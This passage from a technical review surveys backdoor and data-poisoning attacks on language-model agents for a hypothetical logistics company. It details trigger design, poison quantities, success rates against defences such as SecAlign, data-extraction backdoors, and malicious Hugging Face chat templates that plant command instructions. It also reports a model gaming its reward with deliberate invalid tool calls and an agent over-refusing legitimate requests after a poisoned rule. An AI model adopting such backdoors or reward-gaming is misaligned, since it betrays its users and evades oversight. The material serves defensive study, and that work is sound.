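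Syros and colleagues planted three such commands, which deleted the user's project, leaked whatever the user typed at the command line, or opened the computer to remote control. They fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean recordings and 1,200 poisoned ones, then inserted the trigger into five popular open-source projects. Average success rates ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%. With 240 or fewer poisoned recordings, the one command they tested never worked on those projects, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data. The attack therefore suits someone who controls the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. The results don't show that it would work for someone who can only slip a few examples into another developer's dataset.

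The software around the model also affected the results. All the poisoned recordings came from one coding agent, Claude Code. In that agent, a backdoor worked 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The rates were 74% and 77% in another agent, Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which formats commands differently.

A trigger can stay in an agent's memory after the first exposure. In Zhang and Pei's design, the attacker's server returns search results containing the trigger words, and the model repeats them in its answer. The conversation history then sets off the backdoor on the next turn, even if the user has changed the wording. An agent that saves notes between sessions could reload a trigger in the same way weeks later. Hu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used only an agent's long-term memory or document store, without poisoning any training data.

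A backdoor's trigger can include the tools an agent has been given. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to leak a secret at the start of any conversation in which it had a tool for running commands. Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that required both a trigger phrase and a particular tool in the agent's tool list. When the tool was present, the backdoor worked 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. It never worked without the tool. A company that tests a model in a plain chat window before connecting it to tools could miss either backdoor.

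### Prompt injection backed by a backdoor

An attacker can also plant a trigger that makes the model obey whatever instruction comes with it. The attacker can then decide what to ask for after the model is in use, rather than fixing the command in advance.

In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2% of which they had poisoned. Each poisoned example contained an ordinary request, then a second request with the trigger before and after it, then the first request again. The answer addressed only the second request. None of the requests was harmful, so a filter for harmful content would have had little to detect.

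They then trained defences into the models using about 20,000 further examples, each with an unwanted instruction inserted into the text the model was meant to process. One defence, StruQ, teaches the model to answer the user's request and ignore the inserted instruction. Another, SecAlign, also shows the model the wrong answer and trains it to prefer the right one.

For each model, the table compares the best ordinary injection with the backdoored version. Each range covers the three models. In the phishing task, the inserted instruction was to output only the address of a fake website. In the last task, it was to reveal a password that the system prompt said to keep secret.

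| Task | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Backdoored injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | None | 71.2–100% | 100% |
| Phishing | StruQ | 7.0–39.4% | 96.4–100% |
| Phishing | SecAlign | 0–0.4% | 97.8–98.2% |
| Advertising a company | SecAlign | 1.4–1.8% | 50–100% |
| Answering an unrelated question | SecAlign | 0–0.6% | 90.0–99.4% |
| Revealing a password | SecAlign | 9.6–55.8% | 59.1–63.5% |

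The backdoor added little to attacks on undefended models, because ordinary injections already succeeded every time on two of the three models. Against the SecAlign defense, the backdoor raised the success rate on the phishing task by more than 97 percentage points.

The gain was smaller when the model had to reveal a password. With the SecAlign defence, the backdoor raised the attack success rate from 11.5% to 59.1% on Llama 3, but only from 55.8% to 63.5% on Mistral, where the defence was already failing against ordinary injections.

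SecAlign probably fails for the same reason that clean fine-tuning leaves many backdoors in place. Its training examples never contain the trigger, so they teach the model to ignore only instructions without it. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but one of their results fits it. SecAlign halved the success of the backdoored advertising attack on Mistral, and they suggest this was because some of its training examples happened to resemble the advertising instructions.

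The attack also needs enough poison. On the one model and task tested, 500 poisoned examples (0.5% of the data) worked about as well as 2,000. With 100 examples (0.1%), the attack succeeded about 70% of the time on an undefended model and about 7% after StruQ. Training on examples without the trigger can evidently weaken a backdoor that is already weak, much as clean training did in Zhan and colleagues' agents. Such defences may therefore force the attacker to plant more poison, though they fail once there is enough.

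Two other defences were filters for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but repeating the original request made the poisoned examples more probable than clean ones. Chen and colleagues also mixed the poisoned weights with those of the clean pretrained model and fine-tuned the result on clean data. This eliminated the phishing attack on Llama 3, but the advertising attack still worked 50.2% of the time on that model and more than 90% of the time on the other two.

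In one example, Llama 3 refused a harmful request even with the trigger present. The backdoor had made the model obey a different author but had not removed its safety training. That training would do little to protect Quillbrook, because no safety training would make a model refuse to pay a deposit.

### Making a model easier to inject

In 2024, Shao and colleagues built poisoned alignment data that gives a model a general tendency to switch to the newest instruction, so the attack needs no trigger. Each poisoned example contains two requests joined by wording typical of prompt injections, such as a false statement that the first task was complete.

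The experiments covered four open models and 49 combinations of tasks, such as inserting a summarising request into a message the model was supposed to check for spam. The training data contained 1,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. Average attack success rose most for Llama-3-8b-Instruct on one of the two datasets, from 0.37 to 0.70. Across the other seven combinations of model and dataset, the gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.32.

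Those figures count an attack as successful only if the model completes the injected task and doesn't complete the original one. If completing both also counts, success on Llama 3 rose from 0.56 to 0.71, a gain of 0.15. So more than half of the headline gain came from the model no longer completing the original task. This matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because users would probably notice that their own request went unanswered.

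The trained habit carried over to injections worded differently from those in the poisoned examples. When Shao and colleagues instead used a conventional secret word as the trigger, the model did not become more vulnerable to ordinary injections.

It's unclear whether this weakness would survive a defence like SecAlign, because Shao and colleagues tested detectors but not defensive training. Their poison teaches the model to obey inserted instructions in general, and SecAlign trains it to ignore them in general. The defence should therefore counteract this poison much more directly than it counteracts a backdoor with a trigger. If so, the attack without a trigger would be harder to detect but easier to undo. Applying SecAlign to both kinds of poisoned model could settle this.

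BEAT, one of the detectors, examines each input at run time. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught at least 98% of the most elaborate injections against the models trained on preferences, but only 12% to 16% of the simplest ones.

### Attacks that recover private data

In another kind of chain, the attacker tampers with a model, waits for the victim to fine-tune it on private data, and then recovers some of that data.

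Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edited a model's weights so that fine-tuning would store copies of individual examples in them. Their basic device is a single neuron whose output is

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is a training example in numerical form, and w and b are weights set by the attacker. The attacker chooses them so that the neuron stays at zero for almost every example. When one example does activate it, a training step with step size η changes the weights to

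w′ = w − ηg·x and b′ = b − ηg

where g measures how much the neuron's output affects the model's error. The change in w is therefore a scaled copy of the example. An attacker who knows the starting weights and can read the final ones recovers it by division:

x = (w − w′) / (b − b′)

Later examples would overwrite the copy if they activated the same neuron. Feng and Tramèr therefore arranged the surrounding weights so that the first activation usually pushes the neuron's output to zero for the rest of training. This works when the model misclassifies the captured example, which has a probability of about 1 − 1/C with C possible labels, or 98% with 50 labels.

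The method also worked on BERT, an older language model, and on an image model. It recovered dozens of training examples, including nearly perfect copies of questions. This version of the attack requires reading the fine-tuned weights, so it would not work against a company that kept them private. The changes to the models made them less accurate, and the reported results leave out training runs in which the model stopped working properly.

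Recovering a whole example through queries alone worked only on a small image classifier, where it took fewer than 10,000 queries. A more modest attack used queries to reveal whether a particular record, chosen in advance, had been in the training data, and it worked perfectly. A record's presence could be sensitive if, for example, the data came from patients with one disease.

Feng and Tramèr cite 2022 work by Tramèr and colleagues in which poisoning made a model memorise more of its training data, which strengthened attacks on that data's privacy. A separate paper with the same main title as Feng and Tramèr's, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), reports that poisoned pretrained models leaked details of their later training data with much higher precision. It recommends that developers publish file fingerprints, which would at least expose altered copies of their models.

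A newer attack recovers large amounts of text from language models by querying them. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a prompt from their training data that began with a given word. The victim then fine-tuned one of these models on 5,000 private examples. When the attacker gave it the secret instruction, the model produced the victim's prompts, more than 99% of which had never appeared in the attacker's data.

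The attack depends on a common default in fine-tuning software, which trains the model to predict the user's prompts as well as the answers. The model partly memorises both, and the backdoor lets the attacker extract the memorised text. Across models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the private prompts word for word when the attacker had to guess their opening words, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew them.

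Before using a downloaded model, a company might check it for a backdoor by asking it to repeat its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this check could expose a backdoor triggered by a plain-language instruction, but an attacker could evade it by using a meaningless instruction instead. In a model with a meaningless trigger, the secret instruction recovered 35.9% of the prompts. A plain-language request recovered 6.2%, compared with 4.6% from a model with no backdoor.

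Training for longer could make the leak worse, and adding noise to protect individual examples made the model much less useful. The explanation for the attack suggests a simpler defence, training only on the answers. This should remove most of the model's memory of the prompts, though private details in the answers would remain at risk. Limiting each user's requests could also slow or expose the attack, because Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 responses for each opening word, and trying 50 words at that rate would take 100,000 queries.

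Quillbrook would lose little to this attack at first, because all its fine-tuning data is public. That would change in three months, when it plans to train on records of its own jobs, including customers' orders. Removing names and addresses from those records before training would protect customers even if the model had an undetected backdoor.

An agent can also leak information that was never in its training data. When Zhang and Pei's trigger words appear, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like an ordinary search. The server identifies which details are still missing and returns relevant text that steers the conversation towards them. For example, a passage on how internet speeds vary by provider and region may lead the agent to ask which provider the user has and where they live.

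### Defences outside the model

A company can't rely on instructions to control a model that may be compromised. Haryati and Zychlinski used system prompts to forbid the planted action, but their model carried it out in all 20 trials. Training against prompt injection is still worthwhile because it stops attackers who have no backdoor to exploit. But Quillbrook also needs controls that work whatever the model outputs.

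The simplest defense is to limit what the agent has permission to do. Syros and colleagues point out that an agent's permissions limit the damage an attack can cause. Like Hu and colleagues, they recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Neither team measured how much this would reduce its own attack. The argument for firm limits is still strong, since a model can't delete files that its software never lets it reach.

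Restrictions on outbound connections can stop an agent from sending data to an outsider, but only if they cover every route. Haryati and Zychlinski ran their agent in a container that blocked all outside traffic except name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address. The model leaked the secret through those lookups. A server that answered lookups only for approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups were also a sign that something was wrong.

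A strict list of approved sites is harder to use when an agent's job is to search the web. Quillbrook's agent has to visit the sites of carriers it has never dealt with. The company could instead divide the work between two agents. One would browse unfamiliar sites without access to customers' orders, and the other would handle orders without access to those sites. If the browsing agent encountered a trigger, it would have little to leak. This protection would be weaker if the browsing agent could pass free text to the order agent, because the text might contain the trigger.

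Neither measure would stop a false deposit, because paying carriers is part of the agent's job. The £2,000 limit applies to each payment, so ten false bookings could still cost £20,000. A daily limit would cap the total, and a person could approve the first payment to any new account. If the agent made 300 bookings a month and 15 involved new carriers (invented figures), the person would have to check only those 15. The approver should see the account details from the payment system, since a compromised agent might omit important details from its summary.

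Hu and colleagues also suggest having a second model check each action before the software carries it out. This model should come from a different source, because a checker built from the same download might contain the same backdoor. It could also read the agent's written reasoning. In Syros and colleagues' experiments, the models wrote that they had noticed the trigger before acting on it, which would have been an obvious warning sign. When the training examples left out those remarks, the attack's success rate on the open-source projects fell to 1% or less. But they also cite work in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked entirely harmless, so clean reasoning should not be enough to release a payment.

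## Manipulated agents that produce poisoned training data

If an agent follows instructions on an attacker's web page while somebody is recording it to make training data, the attacker may also influence the model trained on that recording. This risk applies to both the recordings Quillbrook downloaded and the job records it plans to train on next.

### Recording a teacher to train a student

Paying people to demonstrate thousands of tasks is expensive, so developers record a teacher agent doing them instead. Each recording is a series of observations, such as the text of a page, each paired with the action the teacher took next. The developers then fine-tune a smaller student agent, which is cheaper to run, to take the same actions when given similar observations.

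The student copies the teacher's mistakes as readily as its good decisions. Boisvert and colleagues exploit this by altering a page or tool that the teacher will use, an attack they call environment poisoning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers already used this name in 2020 for changing how an environment responds to an agent's actions.

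### From an altered page to an altered student

Boisvert and colleagues tried the attack on two standard tests: τ-Bench, where an agent uses software tools to serve a shop's customers, and WebArena, where the agent browses websites.

In the shop, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log compliance checks. Its output contained an instruction for the teacher to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. The team collected 4,000 examples in this setting, and the teacher obeyed the instruction in 200 (5%) of them.

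The websites contained hidden text instructing the teacher to send its current goal to an outside address. The team used an existing collection method in which hundreds of explorer agents with different personalities browse sites without a set task. Their recordings had to pass two filtering stages. After every four steps, up to 40, a second model read a summary of the explorer's actions and wrote a goal that would explain them. Another model then scored how well the actions fit that goal, and the team kept only high-scoring recordings. The final set of about 54,000 examples included 1,242 poisoned ones (2.3%). Both stages check recordings for coherence but not safety, which is probably why one unnecessary step didn't disqualify a recording.

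The team fine-tuned a student model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set, then gave it the same injected text that the teacher had received.

| Test | Task success before training | Task success after | Injection success before training | Injection success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (tools) | 22.6% | 43.8% | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena (web) | 0.6% | 16.3% | 41% | 91.7% |

The students also became much better at their ordinary tasks. In the shop, a model trained only on clean recordings reached 41.7%, so a developer would have seen about the improvement they expected. Two guard programs that stopped the task when they detected an attack made little difference. The better one reduced injection success on the web test to 84.6%, and neither reduced it in the shop.

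### Why this is more than prompt injection

After the student trained on the poisoned recordings, the injection's success rate rose by 83 percentage points in the shop and 51 on the web. Although the student sees the same text as the teacher, ordinary prompt injection alone does not explain this increase, because it would have worked about as often before training as after.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the poison, because the team never tried the injection on a student trained only on clean recordings. Training of any kind might make a model more likely to carry out an injected instruction. The web model completed fewer than 1% of its tasks before training, so it may sometimes have lacked the skill to do what the injection told it to. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 harmless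 recordings raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. A side effect of that size could explain part of the web model's rise from 17% to 100%, but hardly all of it.

The attack is also easier to notice than a backdoor with a short trigger, because the injected text acted as its own trigger and the attacker would have to show the deployed student the whole instruction again. Boisvert and colleagues describe a version with a separate, innocent-looking trigger beside the injection, but they did not test whether that trigger would work alone.

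### Screening the recordings

Recordings made this way contain both the injected text and the harmful action, so they should be easier to detect than directly poisoned recordings. Boisvert and colleagues ran the same four safety filters on them.

| Screening model | Web: true positive rate | Web: false positive rate | Tools: true positive rate | Tools: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
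| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard did far better on the web than on directly poisoned data, where it caught 3.19%. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text manipulated the filters too, since they are language models themselves.

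If a developer used AprielGuard and discarded every web example it flagged, the number of poisoned examples left would be

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

Boisvert and colleagues give 372 as the number of examples left after filtering, which is what a 70% detection rate would leave. Adding GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave at least 299, even if every example it caught was one that had been missed before. For the tool-use data, the best single filter would catch 20.8% of the 200 examples and leave about 158.

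They conclude that enough poison would remain for the attack to work. That is likely for the tool-use data, where 100 directly poisoned examples were enough. It's less clear for the web data, where 225 was the smallest number with any effect and 454 gave near-certain success. Nobody retrained a student on the filtered sets to test this. The figure of 158 may also be too high. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was credited only when it flagged the exact turn that contained the injection, but a developer who discards whole recordings doesn't need it to find the right turn. That developer would also lose about half of the harmless data.

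A detector trained specifically to find compromised logs can do much better. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model to read an agent's log alongside a list of the user's contacts. It labels each step as normal, as the point where an injection entered, as an action that serves the attacker, or as an injection the agent resisted. On 1,722 logs kept back for testing, it caught 98.5% of the compromised ones and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the rest. It also caught 98.6% of the cases in which the agent obeyed the injection for a step or two and then returned to its task, compared with 11.1% for a detector that relied on surface features. It flagged none of the 218 logs in which the agent had resisted an attack, which a developer might want to keep as examples of good behaviour.

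These results may not carry over to real recordings. One model generated all the data, and the names of the invented people and companies showed which invented world each recording came from, which was enough to classify 86.9% of the recordings correctly. The recordings were at most 11 steps long, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. Checking for unfamiliar recipients would also be less useful at Quillbrook, whose agent contacts new carriers as part of its job.

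Once a filter finds a bad action, the developer should probably discard the whole recording rather than just that action. Dixit had a model generate recordings that included harmful actions, such as using resources without permission, then removed those actions from one copy. The model trained on the original recordings leaked information 24.9% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the one trained on the cleaned copy. However, the generating model had instructions to misbehave from the start. An injected teacher behaves normally until it reaches the altered page, so the rest of its recording may be less of a problem.

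### Poisoning through user feedback

Many developers also train on users' votes for or against a model's answers. Users can't write the answers that enter the training data, but an attacker can prompt the model to produce a false statement and then vote for it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voted for the false one whenever it appeared. The random choice matters because training changes a model little if it was already certain to give the rewarded answer.

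The researchers simulated the votes and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. In multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal, the model chose the false answer 51% of the time, up from 5%, or 65% of the time when the attacker's prompts also included the question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%, and it was still 73% with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones.

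The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated false claims only 16% of the time. But with the original 200 malicious ratings, it used an insecure setting in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback strengthens a model's existing behavior more easily than it gives the model new beliefs. If so, attackers are more likely to succeed at reinforcing bad coding habits than at teaching a model invented facts.

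The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones with DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that its models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but that this preference carried over only partly to new prompts.

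### Systems that keep learning

Some companies now continually retrain their models on user behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass tests that check for lost ability. Even without an attacker, the model has learned bad habits this way. The team used to discard attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. The team noticed this and corrected the reward.

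Jackson and colleagues report no poisoning. Each update draws on billions of tokens, and the number of coordinated accounts an attacker would need to influence an update is unknown. But tests that check whether a model has lost abilities would not necessarily catch a backdoor. Fast releases would also let an attacker see within a day whether an attempt had worked.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a framework that learns from tool outputs as well as users' replies. In principle, a hostile tool could influence training by making bad actions look successful, even if the agent ignored the tool's instructions. This remains a hypothesis, but researchers have shown experimentally that attackers can poison a safety filter that keeps retraining on new attacks. In Huang, Chang and colleagues' *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of such a filter's training data made it block up to 100% of a chosen kind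 of harmless request.

Other systems learn by saving written rules or procedures, without changing the model's weights. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on agents that turn recordings of past work into reusable instructions. The attacker influences the recordings, and a trusted part of the system then writes harmful instructions based on them.

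*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes a new security rule after each attack it detects. The attacker injected an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the defence responded with a rule so broad that the agent began refusing legitimate requests to add people. After this single attack, the agent completed 18 of 50 such requests, down from all 50. The defence still blocked the original injection, so the attack made the agent less useful but no easier to hijack.

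### Changes that would break the loop

The attack cannot start if the teacher ignores the injection. In Noor and Jiang's tests, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored all 16 injections, so the defence had no attack to learn a bad rule from. A developer could use this test to choose a teacher, but would need many more trials. A model that obeyed 17% of injections would have about a 5% chance of ignoring all 16, and one that obeyed only 1% could produce hundreds of poisoned examples in a large collection.

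The software running the teacher can also check why the teacher is about to act. In an example from *HARDE* (2026), a monitor traced an invitation to a stranger back to text in a file, blocked it and returned the agent to its user's task. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes the injected text and hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, so that the agent has to plan again. Both methods protect agents in use, but neither has been tested for cleaning training data. A developer who used them for that purpose would need to remove the blocked attempt from the saved recording so that a model trained on the recording would not learn to copy it.

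Limiting how many examples each website can contribute would make the attack harder. With a limit of 20 per site, an attacker would need at least 12 sites to supply 225 examples. The developer would have to record where each example came from. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends keeping such records and also filtering for poisoned content. For feedback, a developer could limit the votes counted from each account and ignore votes on answers that the user's prompt dictated.

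New training data should also have to pass a test before it affects the deployed system. Noor and Jiang tried each proposed rule on harmless requests and narrowed it if it blocked them, which raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 88% with one agent and from 44% to 60% with another. The equivalent for a student model is to run the same set of injections before and after training. A large rise in successful injections would be a reason to reject the new version, although the test could miss an attack if the set doesn't include the attacker's wording.

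Quillbrook can't change how the other firm collected its recordings, but it can choose which of its own to train on. It could use only jobs where the lorry arrived and the customer confirmed delivery. This would exclude false bookings, but not a job in which the agent booked a real lorry and also leaked the customer's order, so Quillbrook would still have to compare every outgoing message and payment with what the customer had asked for.

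## Who could run such a campaign, and what attackers have done

Posting an altered model on a hub takes almost no money or effort, whereas getting into a leading developer's private fine-tuning data usually takes an employee's help or a break-in. Attackers can take only the steps that their access, money and patience allow, and whether combining several is worth the trouble depends on their aims.

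### Four kinds of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, ranks operations against AI developers on five levels. The first involves one capable person, several days and up to $1,000. The second involves several weeks and $10,000. The third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, with roughly ten experts, several months and up to $1 million. The fourth is a routine operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation by such an agency, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

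Banerjee and Aarne compare attackers by motive, skill, access and what they risk if caught. The table applies both schemes to four kinds of attacker. The rows for criminals and lone researchers, and the column on patience, are estimates based partly on the cases below.

| Attacker | RAND level | Access | Money | Patience | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4–5 | Break-ins, recruited staff, suppliers, public data | Few limits | Years | Diplomatic damage, sanctions, retaliation |
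| Insider | 3 | Training data, weights, internal filters | Little needed | As long as the job lasts | Prosecution, civil claims |
| Criminal | 1–3 | Hub accounts, public pages, stolen passwords | Has to earn it back | Days to months | Often only a deleted account |
| Lone researcher | 1–2 | Hub accounts, public pages | Small | Varies | Low, and some want the publicity |

RAND designed its scale for the theft of weights, where the attacker has to break in. Starting a poisoning attack can cost much less. The expired-domain attack on image datasets, at $60, is well within the scale's lowest budget. The main advantage at the higher levels is access to things outsiders can't see, such as a developer's filters and private datasets.

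Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, citing past sabotage of nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Even states have to ration their rarest hacking tools, and they risk retaliation if someone traces the attack to them. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups, which have less money and skill and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public datasets.

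Insiders need far less money because they already have access. A foreign agency can recruit an insider, so the first two rows overlap. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who may be able to override security controls and pass off unusual access as normal business. They know of no case testing whether US computer-fraud law covers employees who corrupt a model using access their job allows. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. The interference disrupted the company's work but, as far as is publicly known, planted no backdoor.

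### What criminals have done on model hubs

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely attackers. They argue that corrupting a model pays much less than ransomware or data theft and takes more skill than the returns justify. They consider one profitable scheme, in which an attacker biases the models that investors consult and buys shares before the bad advice spreads, but they think it is too unpredictable to be attractive.

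Criminals have nevertheless made money from fake models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that Pluto Security traced to September 2026. Seven accounts on Hugging Face published 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. Anyone who let a repository run its own code got a program that mined cryptocurrency on their machine, and some versions also gave the attacker remote control. The most popular repository contained no model. Hugging Face and a Chinese hub, ModelScope, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

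Users and automated systems downloaded these files more than 32,000 times, but the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because one machine can download a file repeatedly and some people never run what they download. Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

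Other cases from 2026 follow the same pattern:

- In March, halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reported a supposed model that consisted of one 10-kilobyte file for taking control of the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.
- In May, a repository posing as an OpenAI project climbed the hub's trending list. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* gives a figure of more than 244,000 downloads, which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer thought the attackers had probably inflated. The Hacker News (2026) links the attack to a server used in an earlier campaign that spread malware through npm, a site for sharing JavaScript software.
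- Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files that installed remote-control programs as soon as someone loaded them.
- VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* relays a finding by the security company Acronis of 575 malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, published by 13 developer accounts.

In November 2026, the software-security company JFrog found a fake Llama model published by a new account. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, the model collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had made it and leaked that machine's secrets. The leak showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and tested the malware. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.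 The account published another fake model five hours later, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

These cases mostly fit Banerjee and Aarne's argument, which is about attempts to change how leading models behave. The criminals used a model's name as bait for ordinary malware. Someone who can already run programs on the victim's computer has little need to make the model misbehave.

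The argument about skill is weaker because altering a chat template takes neither training nor a break-in. The argument about money also depends on what the model can do. Three false deposits from Quillbrook's agent would bring in £6,000, more than the mining campaign's main wallet had received.

### Models armed after publication

Two campaigns in November 2026 changed how models behaved. Düzgün found them by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Five models, from the accounts Mir2k and timdedid, were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

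The Mir2k account published two models, both advertised as having no safety restrictions. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release. That would have let the attacker offer a download as soon as users began searching for those models.

The attacker uploaded the two model files on 22 and 24 November. Each had an ordinary chat template and a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs a model never reads. On 26 November the attacker replaced the templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker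 revised the templates again that day so that the command would search the user's whole profile for the model file instead of looking in one folder.

This is a real attack chain because the hidden program and the template each needed the other to work. It also shows why checking a model once may not be enough, since a reviewer who read only the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. However, everyone who downloaded a model before the change got the hidden program without the instruction that activated it, and even later victims had to run a strange command themselves. The two models had 1,946 downloads, but nobody knows how many people, if any, infected their machines.

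The template in the three timdedid models instead added a false system instruction when the user's message contained a common way of starting a question. The instruction told an agent to download and run a script. The attack combined an altered file with an input that activated it, which ordinary users supplied without knowing. It could work only if the agent followed the instruction and had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

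The evidence for the two campaigns differs slightly. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. It also found a copy of a timdedid model still available on another site, Ollama, with a file fingerprint that matches the one Düzgün published. The Mir2k files have had no comparable outside check. ThreatRoundup's article relies on Düzgün's analysis, so it adds detail but little independent support.

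Five in 3.27 million is also not the share of all models on the hub that are malicious, because the scan looked for tampered templates and data hidden in model files and would not detect a backdoor trained into the weights. A scan on a single day also misses short-lived attacks, such as JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had removed two days earlier.

### Text planted for models to find

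Banerjee and Aarne describe the best-known claim that an outsider poisoned a major model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. Citing an account that Pliny co-wrote, Banerjee and Aarne write that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the repositories, and that the text later let users bypass R1's safety rules.

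The text could also have worked through prompt injection, with no effect on the weights. DeepSeek's chat service could search the web, so R1 might have retrieved the repositories while answering a user and followed the text in them. Banerjee and Aarne mention no test that separates the two explanations, although one should be fairly simple. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so researchers could run the model offline and see whether the bypass still worked. They would also need to try the same request on a similar model that had not been trained on the text, since a strange request can sometimes bypass safety rules without any poisoning.

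Until someone reports such a result, the case is good evidence that text on a public site can reach a model and help a user, but poor evidence that a model learned a backdoor in training. This matters because Banerjee and Aarne use the case as evidence that one person acting alone can poison the pretraining of a large model.

The same uncertainty surrounds the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a study published that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. The chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, often with a warning that the claims were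 disputed.

The clearest evidence in both studies suggests that chatbots found Pravda articles through live search. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited specific articles, which a model with search can do by opening the page. Alyukov and colleagues found that the references appeared mainly when few better sources covered the subject, which also suggests that a search engine had little else to return. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect through training. The network publishes millions of articles a year, and a developer's crawler could easily collect some of them. Measuring that effect would require testing models with search turned off, and preferably comparing models trained with and without the network's pages.

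The campaign may have been worthwhile for its operators even if training played no part. Their pages can take effect through search within days, while training would take months and the operators could not be sure which pages a developer had kept.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

All the altered models above came from accounts that few people had reason to trust. An intruder who controlled a hub's own systems could alter models that thousands of companies already use. Attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company also verified that its published software packages were clean.

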